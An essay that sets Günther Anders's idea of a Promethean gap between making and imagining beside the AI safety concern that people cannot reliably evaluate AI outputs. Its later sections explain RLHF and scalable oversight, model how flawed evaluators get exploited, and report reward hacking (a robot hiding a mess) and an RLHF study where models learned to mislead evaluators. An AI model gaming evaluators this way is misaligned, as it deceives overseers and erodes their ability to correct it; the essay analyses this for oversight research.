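# The Promethean gap and the limits of human evaluation of AI outputs

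## Two claims about human limits

The Promethean gap is a concept in the philosophy of technology: the growing distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for. The philosopher Günther Anders introduced it in 1956 in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*), with the hydrogen bomb as his main case. Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence describe a distance of their own. AI systems, they argue, will produce work that people cannot reliably judge, because there is too much of it or because it is too hard. Call this second distance the evaluation gap. (The phrase has another use in the International AI Safety Report 2026. There, as Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes it, an "evaluation gap" means that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how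 useful or risky a system will be in the world.)

The two descriptions look alike, but they may describe different problems. If the problem is the same, decades of thought about the atomic bomb apply directly to supervising AI. If not, borrowing from Anders could lead people to choose the wrong remedy.

### Anders after Hiroshima

Anders held that people can now make things whose effects they cannot picture, respond to with proportionate feeling, or take responsibility for. This gap grows as technology advances, and it affects the people in charge of the technology as much as everyone else. Anders wrote in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) that "we are unable to conceive what we can construct".

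His German term is *prometheisches Gefälle*, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. A *Gefälle* is a slope or a drop in level, so English has several versions of the name. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, uses both "Promethean gap" and "Promethean gradient", while Schraube, in the encyclopedia entry *Anders, Günther*, prefers "Promethean discrepancy". The book went a long time without an English translation. The first, by Christopher John Müller, is dated December 2025 in the publisher's announcement, which appears in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025).

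Anders (1902–1992) came from Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, and grew up as Günther Stern, son of the psychologist William Stern. He took his doctorate in 1923 as a student of the philosopher Edmund Husserl and also studied under Martin Heidegger. According to Marcuse, in *Günther Anders (Guenther Anders; Gunther Anders) on the Web*, a Berlin editor with too many Sterns on his staff suggested that he name himself "something different", so he chose *Anders*, German for "different". He was Jewish, and he left Germany for Paris in 1933 and for the United States in 1936, where he lived on menial jobs, including one in a Hollywood warehouse of historical costumes. His marriage to the philosopher Hannah Arendt ended in those years. In 1950 he returned to Europe and settled in Vienna. He co-founded the antinuclear movement with the writer Robert Jungk in 1954, published a diary of a conference in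 Hiroshima, and exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, a pilot from the Hiroshima squadron.

Anders took years to arrive at the idea. In a 1982 introduction, reproduced in French on the website Aphelis, he recalled that the radio news of 6 August 1945 left him in a stupor that lasted for years. He could not write about it until 1952 or 1953, and what he wrote then was hardly more than a confession that he could not picture what "we" had produced. A few days later he saw that this inability was itself the danger, because the bombing could happen again if people were able to produce more than they could picture.

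### AI researchers since 2016

The AI claim was more modest at first. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five practical research problems, including scalable oversight, the task of supervising AI systems reliably when people cannot judge all the work unaided. They were concerned about time, because a person who spent a few hours on a result might judge it well, but nobody can spend that long on every example a system learns from. They added that a machine that learns by trying things out might act too often or too fast for a human to check it.

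None of this puts the work beyond human ability. Researchers have since made the stronger claim that AI systems will produce work people could not judge well even with hours to spare. The evaluation gap covers both a shortage of time and a shortage of ability. More evaluators, or more patient ones, would help with the first but might do nothing for the second.

### How human judgement gets into a language model

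For many kinds of machine, errors in human judgement matter mainly after the machine exists, when someone misunderstands what it does or misuses it. Language models differ because developers have used human judgement to build them.

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It does this repeatedly to produce an output, such as an answer, a story, a computer program or a proof. Predicting text well does not make the output true or useful. A model that has learned to continue web pages will continue a question the way web pages tend to, which may not be with a correct answer.

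Training on human feedback is one way to close that distance. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, then the main language model of the company OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type in).
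2. The model produced several responses to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a response and returns a single number: its prediction of how much the contractors would like it.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each attempt, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

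The third step used no human labels. The reward model replaced the contractors, so a limited number of human rankings guided a much larger amount of training.

Judged by the contractors' preferences, the training worked very well. They preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the trained model and GPT-3 were the same size, they chose the trained model's output about 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred the trained models at about the same rate, so the result does not merely reflect the taste of one small team.

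But the contractors' preferences were used both to train the model and as the main way to evaluate it. Suppose that people who rank answers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model learns to score confidence highly, the language model learns to sound confident, and evaluators with the same weakness then report an improvement, even if they are a different group from those who ranked the training answers. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

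How much this matters depends on the task. One of their sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and comes home. Anyone who can read can rank such stories. Summaries are also manageable, since an evaluator can check them against the original for invented material. On tasks of that sort, where the answer should contain nothing absent from the source text, invented material fell from 41% of outputs to 21%, and there is good reason to believe the figure. But an evaluator who cannot follow a long mathematical proof can only rank it against others by how good it looks.

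Ouyang and colleagues took their method from work in 2019 and 2020, in which researchers had trained models to continue texts in a given style and to summarise them. The method belongs to "post-training", the refinement of a model after its initial training on large datasets. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability come increasingly from this stage.

### Checking and understanding

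So far, "judge" has meant both verification and comprehension. Verification means establishing that an output is correct or acceptable, with or without understanding it. Comprehension means understanding why it is correct and what follows from it.

Arithmetic shows the difference. Somebody claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can verify this by multiplying, and will know that the claim is true without any idea how the person found the two factors. Comprehension comes from noticing that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, which is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into a product:

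90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

A person who sees this knows why the claim holds and can do the same for other numbers. It is also possible to understand something without having checked it. An engineer may fully understand why a type of bridge stands up, and what would happen to the town below if it fell, without having checked the calculations for this particular bridge.

Arendt made a related distinction in *The Human Condition* (1958), in a passage that Aphelis sets beside Anders's essay. She feared that people might never be able to "think and speak about the things which nevertheless we are able to do". Know-how would then be separated from thought, and people would need artificial machines to think and speak for them. Her distinction is between doing and understanding, though, and she does not discuss whether someone might reliably check a thing without understanding it. That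 possibility matters a good deal for AI, because if people can verify work they do not comprehend, an evaluator may need much less than Anders thought human beings needed.

### What would make them the same problem

"The same problem" needs a definition before anyone can argue about it. Two gaps are the same problem if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Do they compare the same kinds of thing?
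2. Does the same human capacity fall short in both?
3. Do they widen for the same reason?
4. Would the same remedy narrow both?

A solution to the first gap would then solve all or most of the second, and a good argument that the first gap does not exist would also count against the second.

At the other extreme, two gaps share only a metaphor if all they have in common is that one quantity outgrows another, a description that fits almost anything. A town's pupils may outgrow its classrooms and its water use may outgrow its reservoir, but the two shortages need different solutions. In between, some of the answers are yes and others are no. If new housing caused both shortages, for example, the town would have two problems with a common cause. Halting construction would ease both, but enlarging the reservoir would not help the schools.

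Anders's gap and the evaluation gap may differ in who does the making. Anders wrote of a gap "between our two faculties", in which the same human beings who make things fail to imagine them. The evaluation gap is between a machine's output and a person's judgement. Whether these are the same comparison depends on whether an AI system's output counts as something people have made. People built the system, but when it produces a proof, no person has worked out that proof.

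Anders argued that human imagination, feeling and responsibility fall short, while AI researchers point to limits in time, expertise and the ability to tell good work from bad. These limits could still be related, for instance if judging a piece of work properly requires imagining its effects on the world.

Comparing causes takes more care, because any two causes will match if they are described loosely enough. Schraube attributes Anders's gap to the pace of technological development and the complexity of its products and their effects. Amodei and colleagues expect safety problems to become more pressing as AI systems become more autonomous and both the systems and their surroundings become more complex. "Faster and more complex" covers both accounts, but it is loose enough to cover air traffic control too. The two gaps share a cause only if the same mechanism widens both. Training on human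 feedback is a candidate on the AI side, since it adjusts outputs to whatever evaluators reward. Anyone who thinks the gaps are the same must either find a counterpart to this mechanism in Anders or show that it is a side issue.

Anders wanted people to widen their moral imagination (*moralische Phantasie*), the trained ability to picture and feel the effects of what they help to make. AI researchers look for procedures that extend the reach of a small amount of careful human judgement. If the two limits are a single problem, a remedy for one should help with the other. A training course that enabled people to grieve for a hundred thousand strangers as they would for one should also make them better at judging an AI system's work, or at least show how they could become so. Likewise, a procedure that let ordinary people catch every serious error in an AI system's output should also help the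 people who build and command nuclear weapons.

A yes to one of the four questions settles little by itself. For example, aspirin relieves headaches and helps prevent blood clots, but the two are different conditions.

No published work appears to compare the two gaps in this way. Dawsey, a historian of Anders's thought, comes close when he ends by asking whether technologies such as AI so outpace people's "moral and imaginative capacities" that they become obsolete. His question extends Anders's gap to AI but doesn't address whether anyone can check AI's work. Arguments for and against treating the two gaps as the same therefore have to draw on premises from people who were not arguing with each other.

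## Anders's argument that we can make more than we can imagine

Anders makes his argument about the bomb most fully in the last chapter of *The Obsolescence of the Human*. In 1956 he published "Reflections on the H Bomb" in the American magazine *Dissent*. It is a shortened English version of a chapter of the book, according to the Anders pages at UC Santa Barbara. "Commandments in the Atomic Age" followed in 1957. In 1959 students at a seminar in Berlin asked him for a discussion paper, and he gave them "Theses for the Atomic Age". The English translation came out in 1962, and a Mexican journal reprinted the Spanish translation as "Tesis para la Era Atómica" in 2019.

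Anders did not write in numbered premises, but the argument that runs through these texts has five steps:

1. Each human faculty, such as making, imagining, feeling or taking responsibility, has a limited capacity, and some faculties stretch more easily than others.
2. Technology has enlarged the capacity to make and destroy things almost without limit, while the other capacities have hardly grown.
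3. People can therefore cause effects that they cannot imagine, feel or answer for.
4. What normally holds people back from a terrible act is that they can imagine and feel its effects.
5. So the larger the deed, the weaker the inhibition against it.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the Promethean gap, and steps 4 and 5 explain why Anders thought it could end the world. A reader can accept that the gap exists and still doubt that it is so dangerous.

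### How far each faculty stretches

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant asked what human reason can and cannot know. Anders wanted a similar inquiry into every faculty, and in *Reflections* he called for a "Critique of Pure Feeling" that would find the limits of human emotion. In a passage that Dawsey quotes from Müller's translation, he wrote that each faculty has "its own relationship to size and scale". A faculty's capacity is how much it can hold, and its elasticity is how far it can expand. A faculty with a small capacity may still be very elastic, just as a small balloon can stretch to hold more than a large bucket.

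Anders thought that for most of history, people could imagine more than they could make. They pictured flying, for example, long before they could fly. He called modern people "inverted" Fausts. Faust, the scholar of German legend, longed for the infinite and had boundless feelings, but suffered because his knowledge and power were finite. In Anders's view, modern people's knowledge and power exceed their capacity to feel.

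Anders gives little evidence that imagination and feeling have stayed the same, and mostly relies on readers to recognise this failing in themselves. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his earlier philosophy, which Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, traces to a 1929 lecture. The young Anders argued that human beings have no fixed nature and that instability is their essence, so it is unclear why their feelings should be so rigid.

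In *Reflections*, Anders leaves open whether emotional capacity has an absolute limit. His argument does not require one, because the gap grows whenever our capacity to make things expands faster than our capacity to feel.

A more serious difficulty is that Anders seems to compare what a whole society can make with what one person can feel. It takes thousands of people to make a hydrogen bomb. If a hundred thousand people each mourned one victim, their mourning might match the deed.

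Anders answers this with his account of modern work, in which each participant in a large organisation sees and performs only a small part of the job. Their combined work can produce a bomb, but their scruples don't combine in the same way, because nobody has been given the whole deed to judge. Anders wrote that the conscientious work of many specialists can add up to a monstrous lack of conscience. This is probably his best reason for step 2, since it explains why the change that increased our power to make things did not increase our capacity to feel responsible for them.

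### Gefälle

A *Gefälle* is a slope between two levels, and English translations keep different parts of that image. "Gradient" and "incline" keep the slope, "gap" keeps only the separation, and "discrepancy" loses the image. Grelz prefers "differential", and her translation of Anders's definition describes humans as "increasingly out of sync" with the products they use, by a margin that widens every day. The gap is therefore one of timing as well as size. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, bases her reading of the book on this idea that humans lag behind their own technology.

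In a single sentence of the English text of "Commandments", the reader's task is to bridge the "gap" between making and imagining and to "level off" the "incline". These tasks differ slightly, because leveling a slope requires raising the lower end or lowering the higher one, while bridging a gap leaves both sides where they are. Neither "gap" nor "incline" is Anders's own word. According to Aphelis, his wife Charlotte Zelka translated the essay in 1959 so that he could send it to Eatherly, the Hiroshima pilot.

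The slope also fits Anders's claim that the two sides remain connected. He wrote in *Reflections* that the part of a person that produces and the part that feels hang together by "the thinnest of threads", and that the stronger part drags the weaker one behind it. The German words for the two sides are *Herstellung* (making) and *Vorstellung* (imagining), both from the verb *stellen*, to put or place.

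### Four forms of the gap

In the book Anders names four gaps, which Dawsey lists:

- **Making and imagining.** People can build hydrogen bombs, but they cannot adequately imagine what the bombs would do.
- **Doing and feeling.** People can bomb hundreds of thousands of others, but they cannot mourn them or feel remorse in proportion.
- **Knowledge and conscience.** People know more than their conscience responds to.
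- **Device and body.** The human body does not fit the machines that people have built for it to work with. Anders called the resulting embarrassment "Promethean shame", the feeling of being a badly designed thing among well-designed ones.

Anders held that in every gap between human capacities, one capacity runs ahead and the others fall behind. Karl Marx had argued that a society's culture and ideas lag behind changes in its economy, and Anders treated this as only one such gap among many.

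The claim of a single structure works well for the first three gaps. The body is different because it is not a faculty, and it could fall short of a harmless machine. A typist whose fingers cannot keep up with a keyboard, for example, has no moral problem. Yet Anders introduces the gap between device and body with "finally and above all", even though his argument about the bomb does not depend on this gap.

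Grelz finds further pairs in the book, including what people can produce and what they can use. Anders illustrates that pair in the "Theses" with bombs. He argues that once a country has enough to kill everybody, making more or better ones is pointless, because nobody can be "deader than dead". He also observes that engineers had even begun to improve bombs by making them worse, since the "clean" bombs of the 1950s were an attempt to reduce their effects.

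### One, ten and a hundred thousand

Anders illustrated the gap with numbers in "Commandments". He wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one human being and may be able to imagine the murder of ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand "causes no difficulties whatsoever".

On these figures, action exceeds imagination by a factor of ten thousand and remorse by a factor of a hundred thousand. We can also imagine more than we can feel. The figures are illustrations, and Anders changed them freely. In *Reflections*, people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city.

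Anders argued that someone who murders one person can still react to the crime in a human way, because the capacities to act and to feel are then roughly the same size. His argument concerned the killer and did not depend on adding up deaths to show that a massacre is worse than a murder. In the same essay he denied that deaths can really be added, since each is unique.

The example needs more than a limit on feeling. If remorse, and the dread of it beforehand, grew with the number of victims up to a ceiling, a bomber crew would be at least as reluctant to kill a city's population as to kill one person. That would be far too little reluctance for so many deaths, but still a lot, because most people would find it very hard to kill even one person. To conclude that mass killing is *easier*, Anders has to assume that the reaction breaks down beyond some number of victims. The table shows the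 difference between a ceiling and a breakdown, using invented units in which the proper reaction to one death is 1.

| Victims | Reaction in full proportion | Reaction with a ceiling | Reaction that breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | close to 0 |

The last column is Anders's view. He wrote that people's inhibitions, fears and regrets stand "in inverse ratio" to their deeds.

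Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is too small to produce a reaction, from the Latin *limen*, a threshold. To name the breakdown, Anders proposed in the "Theses" that there is an upper threshold too. He called a stimulus *supraliminal* if it is too large to produce a reaction or set off any braking mechanism, and he thought nobody had studied such effects. (Psychologists usually use "supraliminal" to mean almost the opposite, a stimulus strong enough to notice.) Pollman points out that in the book Anders extended the idea to history and described the new human condition as "historically supraliminal".

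Anders supports the idea of an upper threshold with examples rather than measurements, and his examples involve more than size. He observed that people would rather shake hands with a man who had dropped a bomb on countless victims than with a man who had murdered one person. But people also shake hands with soldiers who have shot a single enemy. The murderer acted on his own account, whereas the bomber was in uniform and following orders in a war, which may explain the handshake better than the number of dead does.

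Distance is another complication, because a bomber can press a button and never see the victims. Anders complained that traditional ethics had no category for someone who merely "touches off" an effect that others have prepared almost completely. But he insisted that technical distance was not the whole explanation, because mass murder lies outside anything people can picture or take an emotional position towards.

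Separating the effect of distance from that of size would require cases of people who killed on a vast scale at close range. Anders's other main example, the Nazi extermination camps, comes nearer to that. He claimed that the exterminations were possible precisely because they went beyond the moral imagination of those who carried them out. He also noted with horror that the same man could be a camp guard and a good father while keeping the two roles entirely separate. But camp guards could see their victims, so it is hard to believe that they lacked a picture of the effects. Hatred, obedience and habit are obvious rival explanations. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, gives a more moderate reading of Anders in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, in which he held that the Nazi horrors had roots in modern technology as well as political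 ideology. The camps support that claim much better than they support the claim that there is an upper threshold.

Anders admitted that he exaggerated, and he regarded exaggeration as a method. *History after Hiroshima* (Dawsey, 2004) quotes the foreword to a 1982 book in which he called himself an advocate of "militant theses" that at least deserved to be attacked. Showing that some bombers do feel something therefore does little to weaken his argument. Anders himself corresponded with one such man, and the American edition of their letters is titled *Burning Conscience*.

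Part of the argument holds without the exaggeration. If feeling only levels off, the gap remains, and so does a weaker form of step 5, in which inhibitions do not grow with the size of the deed and killing a city is no harder than killing a man. Even that would be frightening. The stronger form, in which killing a city is *easier*, is unproven.

Step 4 is also open to doubt, because imagination and feeling are not the only things that restrain people. A general may hold back because the enemy would retaliate, and he can work that out without vividly picturing burning cities. Anders would not accept this. He argued in "Commandments" that nobody has ever made a thing whose only use was not being used, and that the bomb had already been used on two cities. But no other country had the bomb in August 1945, so nobody had to fear atomic retaliation. Hiroshima therefore shows that feeling failed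 to prevent the bomb's use, but it is little evidence about whether fear of retaliation can. Anders also objected that fear itself is too small for the danger, but deterrence may need only a modest amount of it.

### Inverted utopians

In the "Theses", Anders called modern people *inverted utopians*. Utopians cannot produce the better world they imagine, whereas modern people cannot imagine the world they are producing. He thought this was the defining moral fact of the age. Earlier moralists had worried about conflicts between the spirit and the flesh, or between duty and inclination. A person could feel both sides of those conflicts, but a modern producer can finish a day's work on a weapon without any inner struggle.

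Inverted utopians struggle partly because of what they would have to imagine. Anders remarked that it is hard enough to imagine that someone you love no longer exists. But when one person dies, the rest of the world remains as a background from which that person is missing. A nuclear war that killed everyone would remove the background too, leaving nobody to grieve or to remember that there had been anything to lose. A hundred thousand deaths are too many to imagine, but the end of humanity is hard to imagine for a different reason, because every ordinary way of imagining a loss includes someone who has lost something.

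Anders distrusted modern technology, and he trusted imagination more than the senses. He called perception a "false witness" because the senses reach only what is nearby, while the effects of modern actions spread much further. A button that launches a missile looks like a button that calls a lift, so understanding what it does requires imagining what happens elsewhere and later. Anders therefore thought that people who trust only what is in front of them are the ones escaping from reality.

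### What people already know

Anders argued in *Reflections* that people know more, and make greater things, than they can imagine or feel. His statement in "Commandments" that "we know not what we are doing" is false if taken literally, and he knew it. The designers of the hydrogen bomb knew that it worked, and newspaper readers knew that it killed. His own argument depends on such knowledge, since he accused people of "criminal negligence" for carrying on as if they did not know that test explosions affect the health of later generations, when in fact they did.

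Anders thought people lacked a response that fits what they know. A city full of dead people, he wrote, "remains a mere word". Someone might correctly calculate how many people a bomb would kill in Vienna, give a lecture on the subject, and then go to lunch. A more exact number would not disturb them.

Anders does sometimes describe failures that are closer to ignorance. For example, a specialised worker who makes one component may have no idea what the finished product will do. Anders argued that someone who cannot see the whole process cannot have a conscience about it, and he linked conscience to knowledge through the Latin *conscientia*, which contains the word for knowledge. This can be reconciled with his claim that knowledge has outrun conscience if the organisation as a whole has the knowledge but most of its members do not.

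Anders also thought that people were wrong to classify the bomb as a weapon. A weapon is a means to an end, and a means should be smaller than its end and disappear once the end is achieved. Pollman quotes his conclusion that even the smallest effect of the bomb would exceed any human purpose, political or military. People who discuss its "tactical" use therefore misunderstand what kind of thing it is. Anders tried to correct this mistake in thinking by ordinary argument.

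A rough way to distinguish these failures from the Promethean gap proper is to ask whether an explanation would help. A manager can tell the worker what the component is for, and a philosopher can explain why "weapon" is the wrong word. The gap is what remains after everyone has heard the explanation and agrees with it. Anders wrote in the book that "nobody is immune", whatever their rank, and he included politicians and generals, although they had read more of the reports than anybody.

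### Capitalism and the human "we"

Dawsey objects to this "nobody". He values Anders's account of human limits but thinks Anders looks for the cause in the wrong place. Anders tends to separate technological change from capitalism, the system in which firms must compete and accumulate, and shape technology to do so. He instead blames a failing rooted in human nature, which workers and owners share. Anders wrote that it would be "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. If everybody has the same failing, Dawsey asks, what happens to the conflict between classes, and which social force would resist the rule of machines? Dawsey suspects a "fetishism of technology", in which machines appear to have powers that belong to the social relations behind them.

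The objection is strongest against step 2, because Anders describes how organisations divide up responsibility but says much less about why they keep producing larger and larger things. Competition for profit and competition between states are both serious candidates for the cause. The objection is weaker against the claim that feeling falls short. A bomber crew from a classless society would find it no easier to imagine a hundred thousand dead. The Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of industry, also built hydrogen bombs, and Anders wrote that the problem was urgent "both in the East and the West".

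He also had a reason to speak of human beings in general. He pointed out in the "Theses" that radioactive clouds cross borders, so everyone is within deadly reach of everyone else. His translator Müller discusses this general way of speaking in an essay for Thesis Eleven's *Utopia Inverted* (2019), using the examples of radioactive material and digital data, neither of which people can perceive with their senses. If the threat is common and invisible to everyone, speaking of "the human" is at least not an evasion.

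Other readers place Anders closer to Marx than Dawsey does. Van Munster and Sylvest argue that he was trying to update Marxism for an age of technology. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* presents his work as a warning about capitalist technologies in particular. Pollman reports a reading by Margret Lohmann that explains why opinions differ so much. Marx had argued that commodities hide the social relations behind them, and on Lohmann's reading Anders deliberately reversed this by writing about those relations as active forces. If Lohmann is right, what Dawsey suspects is fetishism was partly a literary device. The device can still mislead readers, who learn much more from Anders about the bomb than about who ordered it.

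Anders saw that his "we" could be abused. The editors of the Spanish "Theses" quote a passage from *The Obsolescence of the Human* in which he partly withdraws it. He wrote that it would be absurd to claim that most of humanity had wanted, planned or made the bomb, and dangerous too, because the claim would be very convenient for the few who really control it. A phrase like "the suicide of humanity" gives them an alibi. So he held that everyone shares the incapacity, but that not everyone shares the guilt for what has been built.

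This is hard to reconcile with *Reflections*, where he wrote that so many people and steps lie behind an explosion that nobody counts as its agent. He responded by moving guilt from the past to the present. He argued that whatever excuse people had before, they now know what the bomb means, and anyone who understands it and fails to alert others becomes guilty from then on. This position does hold people responsible, which partly answers Dawsey, but it still does not identify the interests that keep the bomb in production.

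Critics could also use Anders's own words to charge him with determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and takes society with it, whatever people decide. He wrote in 1956 that technology "has become our fate". In the second volume of the book, in 1980, he went further and described technology as the subject of history, with human beings merely "co-historical". Schwarz rejects the charge. She argues that Anders criticised people for complying with technology as much as he criticised the technology, and that he never let them, or himself, "off the hook".

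Anders's writing supports Schwarz's reading. "Commandments" is a list of instructions, including one to widen one's moral imagination, and it makes no sense to give people instructions they cannot follow. His remarks about fate are more naturally read as descriptions of how far people have already given way. Schwarz shows that Anders thought people *could* refuse what technology was doing to them, but she does not answer Dawsey's question of which people could do so and whom they would have to fight.

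## Why AI outputs may exceed human evaluation

Anders started from a deed whose effects nobody can picture, while the argument about AI starts from a person's more ordinary task of judging whether a piece of work is good. Researchers expect this task to become harder as AI systems improve, but they have sometimes meant different things by this, and some versions of the claim have much better evidence than others.

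### From scarce judgement to doubtful judgement

Amodei and colleagues illustrated scalable oversight with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray mobile phone, because somebody may have lost it. People in the office could tell it which things are theirs, but they don't want to answer a question about every object. The designers therefore have to train the robot on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that is rewarded when no dirt is visible can get the reward by covering the mess.

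In this version of the problem, somebody can give the right answer. In one experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, for example, a machine would learn a simple task, such as balancing a pole, while seeing its score on a random 10% of attempts. The experimenters would have the other scores but withhold them. The method would succeed if the machine learned nearly as well as one that saw every score.

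Later definitions no longer assume that a correct score exists. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) considers systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) goes further and considers systems much more capable than their supervisors. Since no such systems were available, its experiments replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and trained a larger model on the small model's answers, which were often wrong.

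Recent definitions are at least as broad. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) aims for supervision that stays accurate when tasks are "too complex for direct human understanding and verification". It places itself in a line of work that began in 2018 with several proposals, including debate, for using AI to strengthen the human judgement that trains it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes systems that may exceed people in speed, scale or domain expertise. In its definition, the overseer need not be a person and can be a smaller model or a group of imperfect evaluators, as long as it is trustworthy.

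### Time, expertise and ability

The evaluation gap can arise because the evaluator lacks time, because the evaluator lacks training, or because the work is beyond anyone's ability to evaluate. A reviewer at a bank who has to approve changes to its payment software, for example, could face any of these problems.

- **Time.** She could judge any one change in a day, but forty arrive every morning. The bank can solve this by hiring more reviewers like her.
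- **Expertise.** The change relies on a branch of cryptography that she never studied. Hiring more reviewers like her does nothing, but a cryptographer could judge it, and with enough training so could she.
- **Ability in principle.** Nobody could tell whether the change is safe, however expert and patient. Neither hiring nor training helps.

The reasons people may be unable to evaluate an output can be hard to tell apart. A shortage of time can look like a shortage of expertise, because an expert with only five minutes may do no better than a beginner.

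It is harder to tell whether people lack the time to evaluate an output or the ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the human judge as answering narrow questions, and they count how many answers a method needs. In this model, an argument can be too long for one person to check even if every step is easy. If an AI system produced a proof with a billion steps and each took ten seconds to check, one person would need more than 300 years without sleep. A thousand people working ordinary hours could finish in under a year and a half.

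That is still a shortage of time, though an extreme one, if every flaw shows up within a single step. But some flaws appear only when the steps are taken together. Each clause of a contract may be fair while the contract as a whole is unfair, and someone who reads only one clause will not notice. If seeing a flaw requires holding more of the work in mind at once than any human can, dividing up the checking fails. This is the clearest sense in which humans could lack the "ability in principle" to evaluate an output, and it is a much stronger claim than that reviewers lack time.

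### Why selection favours the evaluator's mistakes

Training on human feedback can teach a model its evaluators' weaknesses, such as a taste for confident answers. A simple formula shows how. For any output *x*,

rating(*x*) = quality(*x*) + error(*x*)

where the error is the amount by which the evaluator overrates the output, and is negative if the evaluator underrates it. A point of error raises the rating exactly as much as a point of quality, so training that rewards high ratings favours both.

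An evaluator's errors distort the ranking of outputs only when they vary from one output to another. If a teacher gives every essay ten marks too many, the best essay still comes top. When the errors vary, the outputs that the evaluator overrates most tend to be chosen.

How much of a high rating is error? Assume that quality and error vary independently and that both follow a bell curve. Then, of the amount by which an output's rating exceeds the average, the share that comes from error is on average

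variance of error ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose an evaluator's errors vary as much as the quality of the outputs does, and the evaluator picks the highest-rated of 10 outputs. On average, that output is about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the evaluator overrates it by another 1.1, so half of its apparent advantage is error. With 100 outputs, both figures rise to about 1.8, but a perfect evaluator would pick an output about 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

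Selection by a flawed evaluator still improved the work, but the overrating grew along with the improvement. The more selective the process, the less the evaluator should trust its rating of the winning output.

The bell-curve assumption is optimistic, however. Quality often has a ceiling. A correct proof, for example, can always look more impressive without being any more correct. Once most outputs are near the ceiling, further selection mostly favors the ones the evaluator overrates. Errors can also be very uneven. If a few outputs fool the evaluator completely, they will rank at the top, and very strong selection may then yield hardly any gain in quality.

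All of this can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive. A gardener who always keeps seed from the reddest tomatoes will get redder tomatoes, whether or not they taste better. The cleaning robot that covers up a mess is another example of this effect. In the procedure Ouyang and colleagues used on GPT-3, the reward model adds its own error, because it only predicts what the human evaluators would have preferred.

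### A thousand solutions

The effect is easier to see when outputs are either right or wrong. Suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions to hard problems, of which 100 are correct, and an evaluator accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. The evaluator judges 815 of the 1,000 solutions correctly, but accepts 95 correct solutions and 180 wrong ones, so only about 35% of the accepted solutions are correct.

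| Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 (95%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 35% |
| 100 of 100 (100%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 36% |
| 95 of 100 (95%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 84% |

Recognising every correct solution barely helps. Rejecting nearly all the wrong ones helps enormously, because there are so many of them.

The result also depends on how often the model is correct. If 900 of the 1,000 solutions were correct, the first evaluator in the table would accept 855 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, so 98% of the accepted solutions would be correct. If only 10 were correct, the figure would be about 5%. The same evaluator will therefore look excellent on problems the model usually solves and nearly useless on those it rarely solves.

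Now suppose the developers train the model to produce more solutions like the 275 that passed. For simplicity, assume the 180 wrong ones among them are of a type this evaluator always accepts. The next 1,000 solutions then include about 345 correct ones and 655 wrong ones of that type, and the evaluator accepts 983 of them. The approval rate has risen from 28% to 98%, while the share of correct solutions has risen from 10% to 35%. Another round of training would slightly lower the share of correct solutions, because the evaluator now rejects only correct ones.

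The evaluator is as careful as before, but now accepts 100% of wrong solutions instead of 20%, because training has removed the ones the evaluator could recognise. No real model copies its training examples this neatly, and real evaluators can learn from their mistakes. But the example still suggests a testable prediction that after training, people will accept a larger share of wrong answers, even if they are just as competent as before.

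### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts and each of its solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF.

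Evaluators approved the answers more often, even though the answers were no more correct than before. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and about 18 on the programming task.

The formula predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a particular situation. The models are now old, and the evaluators had only ten minutes to examine each program. With an afternoon for each, they might have caught many more of the mistakes. The study shows that training can exploit hurried evaluators, but it can't show whether the same would happen with the best evaluators and unlimited time.

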